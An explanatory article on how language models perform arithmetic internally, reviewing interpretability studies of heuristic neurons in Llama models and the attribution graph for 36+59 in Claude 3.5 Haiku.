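# Reuse of arithmetic features across contexts in language models

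## What does it mean for a language model to reuse a number feature?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its developers don't program rules of arithmetic into it, but it learns from text full of sums, price tables, timetables and dates, and it has to get the numbers right to continue such text well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output, have looked for the parts of the network that add. Several groups report that a model uses the same parts in quite different kinds of text. They call this reuse, but the word covers claims of very different strength.

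Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines both this sum and how the model supplies the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The citation contains no plus sign, but the year can be calculated by addition. The journal dates from 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. Both 36 + 59 and 1959 + 36 add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The model might use the same features for both additions, or it might use separate features for sums and citations. It may also have memorised the year of each volume and not add at all in the citation. The output would be 1995 in every case, so telling these possibilities apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

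### How a transformer handles a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, word fragments, numbers or punctuation marks, and the transformer processes those. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) note in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, represents every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as one token. The prompt "226-68=" is therefore four tokens, and the model has to produce 158 in a single step at the equals sign, without writing out any working.

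The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

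What one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so layers near the end can use what layers near the start added. The stream's vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and different directions in it can represent different facts at the same time. For the token "36", one direction might represent that the number ends in 6 and another that it is in the thirties.

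The attention part of a layer moves information between token positions, while the MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. In "36+59=", the model starts with information about 36 at one position and about 59 at another, and it must produce its answer at the equals sign. An MLP therefore cannot combine the two numbers until attention has moved information about both to the same position.

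An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described these layers as a store of keys and values, with one key and one value for each neuron. The key is a pattern: the better the residual stream matches it, the more strongly the neuron activates. The value is a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Leaving out constant terms, the output of the whole MLP is

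a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each a is the activation of one neuron and each v is its value vector. In ordinary text, Geva and colleagues found keys that matched recurring textual patterns and values that favoured the words likely to come next. With numbers, a key might match "both numbers are odd", and the value might raise the probability of even answers.

### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so one that is active in both a sum and a citation may be active for unrelated reasons. This makes neurons awkward units for studying reuse, and many studies look for features instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activations that predicts the presence of a concept, such as "a number ending in 6", and is also causally relevant to it. The structure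 is often a single direction but can be a curved shape such as a circle, and the same concept may have other representations that nobody has found yet. The advantage over neurons may be modest. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues this, using "sparse autoencoders" to refer to a common tool for extracting features. Studies of arithmetic use both neurons and features.

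The features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku work come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLPs (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The training penalises both imitation errors and feature activity, so only roughly a hundred features are active at any token position, out of 30 million in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A person can look through the texts that activate a given feature and try to label it.

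The transcoder imitates the model's MLPs only roughly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, on which the model was more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they therefore fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add an error term at each layer to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. The corrected substitute reproduces the model's activations on that prompt exactly, but it may reach them by different steps.

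From the corrected substitute, the researchers compute an attribution graph, which shows for one prompt which features influenced which others and the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the source feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Full graphs are far too large to read, so the researchers prune them, then group and label the remaining nodes by hand. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The graph for a sum might contain a lookup-table feature, which responds to a pair of properties, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes the matching property of the total, in this case a final 5.

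Barez and colleagues note that transcoders imitate a model less well on arithmetic than on factual recall, which is a drawback for studying number features. A graph can trace information about a journal's volume number to the position where the model writes the year. But because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why attention moved information about the volume number rather than the page number. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

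### Changing the model to see what matters

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers have three main ways to test it, all of which involve altering something inside that model and observing how the output changes.

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from its run on one prompt into its run on another. *PatchLens (2026)* explains the method to non-experts as two prompts and three runs. Nikankin and colleagues use the prompts "226-68=" and "21+17=", whose answers are 158 and 38. They run the model on "21+17=" and save its activations, then run it on "226-68=" for comparison. In the third run, they use "226-68=" again but replace one component's activation with the saved one. If 38 becomes more likely and 158 less likely, that component carries information that distinguishes the two problems.

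Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether the copied part is enough to restore that answer. Copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary to keep the right answer. The result also covers only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "36+59=" and "36+58=" can locate parts sensitive to the last digit of the second number, but it will miss any part that responds to the presence of a sum, because both prompts are sums.

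Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of even answers whenever both numbers are odd. Ablating it should worsen the model's performance on "33+59=" and make little difference to "36+59=". Researchers also ablate everything outside a chosen set of parts to measure the set's faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's performance that remains.

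Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. For example, if two neurons both make answers ending in 5 more likely, removing either one alone may barely change the output.

Steering pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. In the simplest version, the researcher adds αv to the residual stream, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used a variant on calendar questions in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. For example, "What is four months after March?" corresponds to 3 + 4 = 7, or July. They set the model's internal code for the sum to 6 and checked whether the model answered June. If steering produces the expected answer, that is evidence that the direction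 influences the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally computes the answer because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an intervention can produce the expected output through unintended pathways.

### Three claims that "reuse" can make

The weakest claim is that two tasks have a shared code, meaning that the model represents numbers the same way in both. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to recover a property, such as a number's last digit, from the model's activations. If a probe trained on sums also recovers last digits in citations, the two tasks share a code at least in part.

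A stronger claim is that the two tasks share units, meaning the same neurons or features are active in both. The test is to list the active or important units for each task and compare the lists.

Most readers will take "reuse" to mean something stronger still, that the same units do the same causal work in both tasks. One can call this shared work. Showing it requires intervening on the units in both tasks and finding matching effects. The most demanding test patches across tasks, to see whether a result the model computed for a sum can replace one it computed for something else. Shared work can still lead to different final outputs. For example, a unit might help produce "a total ending in 4" both for "6+8=" and for the question of which month comes six months after August, while later layers keep the 14 in the first case and convert it to February in the second.

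A model can encode a number the same way in two contexts but use that code in only one of them. In an invented example, buses leave a stop at 06, 15, 24, 33, 42 and 51 minutes past every hour. A model reads a timetable with a complete row for seven o'clock and a row for eight o'clock that stops at 33, and it writes 42. It also writes 42 when given the prompt "33+9=". A probe finds the same last-digit code on the token "33" in both texts, as expected if the model derives that code from the token itself. In the sum, the MLPs use the code to compute the answer, so erasing it makes the answer wrong. In the timetable, attention copies 42 from the row above, so erasing the code doesn't change the answer.

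The adding neurons might be active on the timetable, since it contains a 33 and a regular gap of nine minutes, but have no effect on the entry the model writes. A list of active units would then correctly show an overlap, but the overlap would not show that the model had added anything.

A milder case occurs in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear (2024)* reports that GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in circles, a natural layout for counting round the week or the year. Yet GPT-2 gets only trivial accuracy on questions that require such counting. This is why Barez and colleagues treat a successful probe as evidence that information is present and say that its use must be tested separately. They add that a very flexible probe may construct the property out of noise. Erasure can also mislead, because if the model holds the same information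 in two places, removing one copy may change nothing even though the model was using it.

Different units can also perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for the connections behind a simple copying task in five small Pythia research models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The search returned different sets of connections for rare and common tokens. Yet the sets transferred broadly to one another's tokens, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the performance. Apparently, many sets of connections were equivalent, and the search returned different ones. The study dealt with copying, and with connections between whole components rather than with single neurons or features, so it is only indirect evidence about arithmetic.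 It is still a good reason to be wary of low overlap counts as well as high ones.

Studies of arithmetic in language models have produced two general accounts of how it works. Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the probability of answers that fit it. The answer comes from their combined effect rather than from a single algorithm. Feucht and colleagues propose that in Llama-3.1-8B, several kinds of task use a common adding mechanism, and later layers convert the total into the form the task requires.

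## What is the evidence that models do arithmetic with a bag of narrow rules?

Early work on arithmetic in language models looked at whole layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They patched one MLP or attention layer at a time between pairs of questions with different numbers, and measured how much the model's answer changed. The MLPs in the second half of the network, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs.

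That figure alone doesn't show what those MLPs contribute, because changing the numbers usually changes the answer too. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, a layer that only passes on the two numbers should still have an effect, while a layer that carries the answer should lose most of its effect. The late MLPs' share fell to 4.4%, but the attention layers behaved much as before. The researchers concluded that attention moves the numbers to the last token, where the late MLPs produce the result. Those MLPs' share was also much smaller than in the original experiment when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%).

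A later paper, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), examines single neurons on one-digit problems. For "3+5=", it lists a handful of important neurons in late layers, all of which promote "8" and "eight". Disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 lowered accuracy on one-digit problems by only 3.9%. But there are only a hundred one-digit sums, so a model could memorise them all, and a neuron that promotes "8" after "3+5=" might be part of either a stored answer or a calculation.

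### Which neurons matter for bare sums

In a study released in October 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226-68=", covering the four basic operations. The numbers went up to 300, which gives so many possible problems that the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The researchers left out problems whose answer needs more than one token, including all those with negative answers, and rounded division down, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11.

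Llama3-8B gets 97% of these additions and 96% of the subtractions right. The older models do much worse, with Pythia-6.9B at 30% and 4% and GPT-J at 23% and 9%. The bare prompt may partly explain their low scores. When Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, added instructions to the prompt and kept to numbers below 100, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% of sums right and GPT-J 80.5%. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that a model had solved to find the parts that matter, so their account of addition and subtraction in the older models covers a minority of cases.

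Patching each MLP and each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) on 100 problems per operation showed that, in Llama3-8B, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads served all four operations, each copying a different part of the problem to the equals sign: the first number, the operation sign or the second number. The first MLP also mattered because it adds information to each number's token, for instance that the number ends in 8 or is greater than 100.

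The researchers call these heads and the MLPs together the arithmetic circuit. In Llama3-8B, its faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Faithfulness here is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, where logits are the raw scores that a model gives to candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities. This measure is more lenient than accuracy because a right answer that scores slightly below a wrong one still gets nearly full credit.

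A probe could recover the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. The researchers then patched the neurons in those layers one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. Very few had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 in each of the 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, was enough for high faithfulness.

### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other, to see what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds only to the first number produces stripes, and one that responds to the sum produces diagonal bands. The researchers defined five families of heuristic from the patterns they saw.

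| Family | The neuron fires when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in a certain interval | subtraction: the answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | a number leaves a certain remainder when divided | subtraction: the answer is a multiple of 8 |
| Digit pattern | a number has certain digits in certain places | addition: the answer has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtraction: the neuron promotes 0 |
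| Multi-result | the answer is one of two to four unrelated values | division: the answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

In the first three families, a rule can apply to the answer or to either of the two numbers in the problem. A rule about the last digit counts as a digit pattern, though it could also count as a rule about the remainder after division by 10.

Nikankin and colleagues also separate direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers, and the neuron's value vector promotes answers that fit the rule. An indirect heuristic depends on only one number, such as "the first number is at most 100". It can't indicate an answer by itself, and its value vector often promotes numbers with no visible connection to the rule. The researchers think neurons with indirect heuristics supply information for later layers.

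A program then assigns the labels. Suppose it is testing a neuron against the rule "the answer is between 150 and 180" in subtraction. With both numbers between 0 and 300, exactly 4,216 problems fit this rule. The program gives every subtraction problem a score:

score = neuron's activation × logit of the right answer in the neuron's value vector

For an indirect heuristic, the score is only the neuron's activation. The program takes the 4,216 highest-scoring problems and counts how many fit the rule. If at least 60% of them (2,530) do, the neuron gets the label. A neuron can get more than one label.

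By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic. The researchers could not name a pattern for the rest. For example, one unlabelled addition neuron in layer 22 most strongly promotes 844, 839 and 568.

The 91% is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. Only about 9% of the subtraction problems have an answer between 150 and 180, so a neuron is unlikely to reach 60% on that rule by chance. But about half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50% on that rule. There are also many rules each neuron could match, since the modulo family alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for a single number. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they set the threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand. The share of unimportant neurons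 that pass the same test would be a useful comparison.

### "226-68=" as a vote

Rules from these families can together identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68 even if no single rule does. The layer-24 neuron for answers between 150 and 180 fires on this prompt, but it supports 31 different answers. Two hypothetical neurons show how other rules could narrow these down. One promotes numbers ending in 8, and the other promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the numbers between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of those only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. All three neurons therefore support 158, while 168 and 188 each have support from two and most numbers have less.

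Neurons contribute different amounts to an answer's score. Each adds roughly its activation multiplied by the answer's logit in its value vector, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Summing the contributions makes the mechanism tolerant of errors, because the model can still output 158 if one of the neurons that should support it doesn't activate. It also lets a set of imprecise rules give an exact answer.

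### What happens when the rules are removed

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on two sets of 100 correctly solved problems for each heuristic, one set that fitted it and one that didn't. They set all the neurons with that label to zero. Accuracy on the problems that fitted the heuristic fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95% to about 66%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other problems.

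So even without the relevant neurons, the model still solved most of the problems that fit the heuristic. The researchers suggest this is because some neurons miss many of the problems their label covers, and because other heuristics also contribute to every problem. Both explanations are plausible if the model combines many heuristics to reach an answer. They also make the theory harder to refute, because both large and small effects would be consistent with it.

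In a second test, they identified the heuristics that applied to each problem and removed the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy dropped much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. This held for all four models. It is the study's best causal evidence, because a list of simple rules was enough to predict which neurons a given problem depends on.

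However, the selection used the correct answer as well as the two numbers. For 226 − 68, it would include neurons that respond to answers near 158. Removing them should lower accuracy whether they work as independent rules or receive a result that earlier layers have already computed. Knowing that a neuron fires when the answer is between 150 and 180 doesn't explain how it gets information about the answer.

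The researchers also asked why Llama3-8B sometimes fails, comparing 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the failed problems than to the solved ones, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain the failures. But together the neurons promoted the right answer slightly more strongly on the solved problems, as measured by their total contribution to its logit. Because the gap is small and the comparison covers only 100 problems, this explains the failures only in part.

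### When the rules appear in training

A model might learn one method of arithmetic early in training and replace it later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance by their standard, to the last step, 143,000.

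The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually during training. At each stage, the neurons that would remain in the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of the heuristic neurons present at that stage. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

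The conclusion holds at most for the training steps examined, and a different mechanism could have appeared and disappeared before step 23,000. Even fully trained, the model solves only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions. A model that is good at arithmetic might develop differently.

Work on long multiplication gives some independent support. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports that models quickly learn to produce the first and last digits of a product but struggle with the middle ones. A simple shortcut can produce the last digit, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A middle digit depends on many more digits. The models first learned the shortcuts that need the fewest input tokens and added more complicated ones later. A model that had learned the general method would be less likely to get the middle digits wrong.

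### Independent rules or parts of something larger?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. Two studies from 2025 suggest that both groups may be describing the same neurons.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit position. They selected neurons whose activations distinguish between sub-problems such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 5 in the units place. They then ran Llama3-8B on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If that group controls only the last digit, the model should answer 573. In the main addition test, replacing the units group changed the answer as predicted in 51% of cases, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. Success rates for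 Llama3-70B were much lower, between 15% and 33.5%.

The digit groups also included heuristic neurons. The units group contained a neuron that responds to even answers, and the hundreds group contained one that responds to answers from 900 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that such neurons are fragments of a digit-by-digit method. They based this on a visual inspection of the top 20 neurons per group and layer, and call it preliminary. Their groups together contained about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama3-8B, while Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5%.

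None of the main experiments involved carrying. When the researchers transferred a units digit that should have carried a 1 into the tens place, the model mostly favoured the answer without the carry. Some part of the model other than the digit groups must therefore handle carries.

Kantamneni and Tegmark instead argue that the neurons read from and write to a periodic code for numbers, which the model manipulates to add. In GPT-J, they found that the inputs to the most important neurons rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers change, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these inputs with fitted curves made of such waves and a straight-line term, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. They acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines the codes of two numbers into the code of their sum.

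The labelling test can't distinguish this account from stored rules. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave of period 10 and peaks when the second number ends in 5. Its highest-scoring tenth of problems would be exactly those where that number ends in 5, so the neuron would match that digit-pattern rule perfectly. The test ignores the rest of the wave, including the weaker response to numbers ending in 4 and 6.

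Nikankin and colleagues name their choice of categories as a limitation. They looked for patterns that people can recognise, and the model may divide up numbers differently. They also warn that their result may not apply to models that split numbers into single digits. Baeumel and colleagues examined one of these, Gemma 2 9B. They found no neurons for the units digit at the step where the model has to produce the first digit of a three-digit answer. Gemma can produce the units digit in a later step, whereas Llama3-8B has to produce all three digits at once.

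### How much do the four operations share?

One measurement in the study bears directly on reuse. Nikankin and colleagues compared the top 3,200 neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B and found an average Jaccard overlap of 54% between two operations. Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of 3,200 with 54% overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each list. At most about 30% of an operation's top neurons can therefore be unique to it. The paper states that roughly 45% are unique, which would still leave most of them shared, but that figure appears to come from subtracting the Jaccard overlap from 100%.

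Baeumel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about addition and subtraction in the same model. They compared the top 100 neurons for each digit position and found that the two operations shared only 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. The two groups selected neurons differently, one by their effect on the answer and the other by how well their activation distinguishes digit sub-problems. The selection method can greatly affect which neurons are found. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a quick gradient-based ranking recovered only 17 of 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified by another method.

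Even the higher overlap shows only that the operations share neurons. Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons separately for each operation, and the same neuron might respond to the size of the answer when adding and to something else when dividing. The idea of a bag of heuristics is also compatible with several tasks using the same heuristics.

The study tested only bare sums, with no words, code, tables or dates in the prompts, so it can't establish whether the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does anything when a model calculates a price or the year of a journal volume. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) point out in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that the evidence for such neurons came almost entirely from symbolic expressions, and they have since looked for them in word problems and Python code.

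## How does a model add 36 and 59?

The labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave to neurons do not explain how a neuron gets information about the answer. An attribution graph can help because it traces each feature's input back to the numbers in the prompt. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published such a graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues used the sum to demonstrate their method, and Lindsey and colleagues also discussed it in their wider study of the model.

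Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out the last digit of the total and its approximate size in parallel, and then combine them. The graph doesn't fit either of the two other methods that Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says the model might have used. One is memorising the answers to all such sums, and the other is the method taught in schools, which is to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

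The full prompt is "calc: 36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't need the prefix "calc:", but an 18-layer research model does much better with it, and the researchers wanted to compare the two. On prompts of this form, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets every sum right and the small model gets 98.6% right. Both have similar families of addition features, but the small model's are less precise, which may be why it makes mistakes.

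### How to read an operand plot

Researchers usually label a feature by reading snippets of text that activate it. For addition, they can be more thorough and test every sum of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues took every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 prompts, and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. An operand plot shows a feature's results on a 100 by 100 grid, the same kind of grid that Nikankin and colleagues drew for neurons. For these prompts, the plot completely describes what the feature responds to.

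Stripes mean that the feature depends on only one of the numbers. If it responds whenever the second number ends in 9, the plot has ten parallel lines, at 9, 19, 29, ..., 99. If it responds when the second number is near 57, the plot has one thick stripe. Ameisen and colleagues call these "add" features, because one can read them as "add something ending in 9" or "add something near 57".

Diagonals mean that the feature depends on the total. The sums 1+4, 2+3 and 3+2 lie on one diagonal, since raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the total unchanged. A "sum" feature for totals ending in 5 produces 20 parallel diagonals (5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195), which cover 1,000 of the 10,000 cells. A feature for totals near 92 produces one broad diagonal band.

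A lookup-table feature is active only when the first number meets one condition and the second meets another. If the first must end in 6 and the second in 9, the feature is active for 6+9, 16+9, 6+19, 36+59 and 96 other sums, which form a regular grid of dots on the plot. These 100 sums are only a tenth of all the sums that end in 5. The conditions can also be approximate, such as "near 36" and "near 60", in which case the plot has a single smudge.

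In ordinary text, it is hard to tell features that plot as dots from those that plot as diagonals. Working only from snippets, Ameisen and colleagues first thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented totals ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 tended to come next wherever the feature was active. They also struggled to distinguish rough features of different widths. The operand plots revealed these mistakes. For most subjects, such as medicine or law, nobody can list every possible input in this way, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch.

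Some conditions specify an exact last digit or an exact range, while others cover a fuzzy range 2 to 50 wide. Many repeat every 10 or every 100, and a few repeat every 2, 5, 25 or 50. Some concern how a number is written, for example whether it starts with 51. Some features are active on most of the sums, and others have irregular plots that look like mixtures of the main types. The irregular ones generally have less influence on the answer. One odd feature promotes "simple" numbers, meaning small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

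### From the two numbers to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku processes each number as a single token and has to produce 95 in one step. Features at the token "36" represent the number itself, its last digit and its rough size (around 30). One of the features for the final 6 also responds to the word "six" and to "June", the sixth month. The token "59" has the same three kinds of features. Attention then moves this information to the equals sign, where most of the computation happens.

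| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | ends in 6; ends in 9 | near 30; near 59 |
| Add features | add something ending in 9 | add something near 57 |
| Lookup-table features | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | near 36 plus near 60 |
| Sum features | total ends in 5 | total near 92 |

The table simplifies the graph. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish one path for the last digit and two for size, one moderately precise and the other rougher. The rougher path includes a lookup feature for "near 40 plus near 50". Anthropic's summary for general readers combines the two size paths. In both versions, the researchers grouped similar features and chose the labels by hand.

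Each size label indicates roughly where a feature's range lies, and the actual number only has to fall within that range. The number 59 is close enough to both 57 and 60 to activate the features with those labels, and the total of 95 is close enough to 92. The model doesn't add the labels together as rounded numbers, so their sums (36 + 57 = 93 and 36 + 60 = 96) don't need to equal 92.

Knowing that the total ends in 5 and is near 92 is enough to identify it as 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105), so even if "near 92" means anything from 86 to 98, only 95 fits. The estimate of size can therefore be off by several units without affecting the answer, as long as the last digit is exact.

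The estimate can't be too rough. If it used only the tens digits, the total could be anything from 30 + 50 = 80 to 39 + 59 = 98, and both 85 and 95 would fit a last digit of 5. For example, 32 + 53 has the same tens digits as 36 + 59 but equals 85. In the school method, the carried 1 distinguishes the two cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku can distinguish them without a separate carrying step because its size features are sensitive to where in the thirties and fifties the numbers lie.

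The two sum features together activate a more specific feature for totals ending in 95, which promotes the answer 95. For two numbers below 100, such a total must be 95 or 195, and 195 is far from 92. Features from earlier stages also promote answers directly. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 makes every answer ending in 5 more likely, and the rough features do the same for every answer in their range. The answer 95 gets the most support because it ends in 5 and is in the right range, which resembles the voting that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Almost no feature represents the whole answer until the very last layers.

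### Why there is a lookup step

The model needs lookup features because a single feature that receives information about two numbers separately can't, in one step, respond to every pair whose total is 5. Ameisen and colleagues show this and call it the parallelogram constraint.

A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the result exceeds a threshold. Write p(a, b) for the total input when the numbers are a and b. Part of it comes from the first number, part from the second, and part is constant:

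p(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

A feature for a total of 5 should be active for 1+4 and 2+3. Adding the inputs in those two cases gives

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) + 2c

Now exchange the second numbers, so that the sums are 1+3 and 2+4:

p(1, 3) + p(2, 4) = f(1) + g(3) + f(2) + g(4) + 2c

The right-hand sides contain the same terms, so the two results are equal. If the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, they add up to more than twice the threshold. The inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same sum, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. The feature would therefore also be active for a total of 4 or 6, however complicated f and g are.

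With an intermediate step, a model can have a feature that responds to 1+4 and 2+3 but not to 1+3 or 2+4. For example, a lookup feature could receive 1 unit of input if the first number is 1 and another if the second number is 4, and become active only when its input exceeds 1.5. It gets 2 units on 1+4, so it is active. It gets only 1 unit on 1+3 and 2+4 and none on 2+3, so it stays inactive on all three. A second lookup feature can detect 2+3 in the same way. A feature in a later layer can then take input from both lookup features and become active whenever either of them is.

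The lookup features don't violate the constraint. For example, 16+29 and 36+59 both activate the feature for 6 and 9. Exchanging their second numbers gives 16+59 and 36+29, which should also activate it because the first number still ends in 6 and the second in 9. This kind of exchange keeps points on a grid of dots but can move them off a diagonal.

Ten combinations of last digits give a total ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8, each in either order. The 100 possible combinations of last digits make up the single-digit addition table. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has memorised this table, as many people do. That requires far less memory than storing the answers to all 10,000 sums separately.

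The proof applies to neurons as well as to transcoder features, provided that each neuron applies its threshold to a single sum of inputs. In the Llama models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, each MLP neuron instead multiplies two such sums, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Such a neuron can avoid the constraint. Suppose both sums equal 1 for 1+4 and for 2+3. For 1+3 they equal 3 and −1, and for 2+4 they equal −1 and 3. Each sum satisfies the equation above, but their product is positive for the right pairs and negative for the wrong ones. The constraint therefore doesn't prove that a Llama model needs lookup features, although the model may still use them.

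Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that intermediate steps can also be traced using neurons. They repeated another case study from the Claude 3.5 Haiku work, in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small sets of neurons that encode single steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. On a subject-verb agreement test, only about 200 neurons were needed to account almost perfectly for the behaviour of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Neither task involves addition, but the first result suggests that intermediate steps in a graph needn't come from transcoder training.

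### What happens when researchers suppress a feature

If the last digit and the approximate size have separate paths, it should be possible to disrupt one without disrupting the other. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing one group of features at a time. They gave the features negative activations because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. They suspect the effect of zeroing is small because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

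Suppressing the "ends in 6" features also suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the sum features for totals ending in 5 and in 95. The "near 92" feature stayed mostly intact. The model then gave 98 as its answer with high confidence. The 9 in the tens place is consistent with the size path still working. Ameisen and colleagues note that 9 plus 9 is 18, so the 8 may come from the model using the remaining last digit twice.

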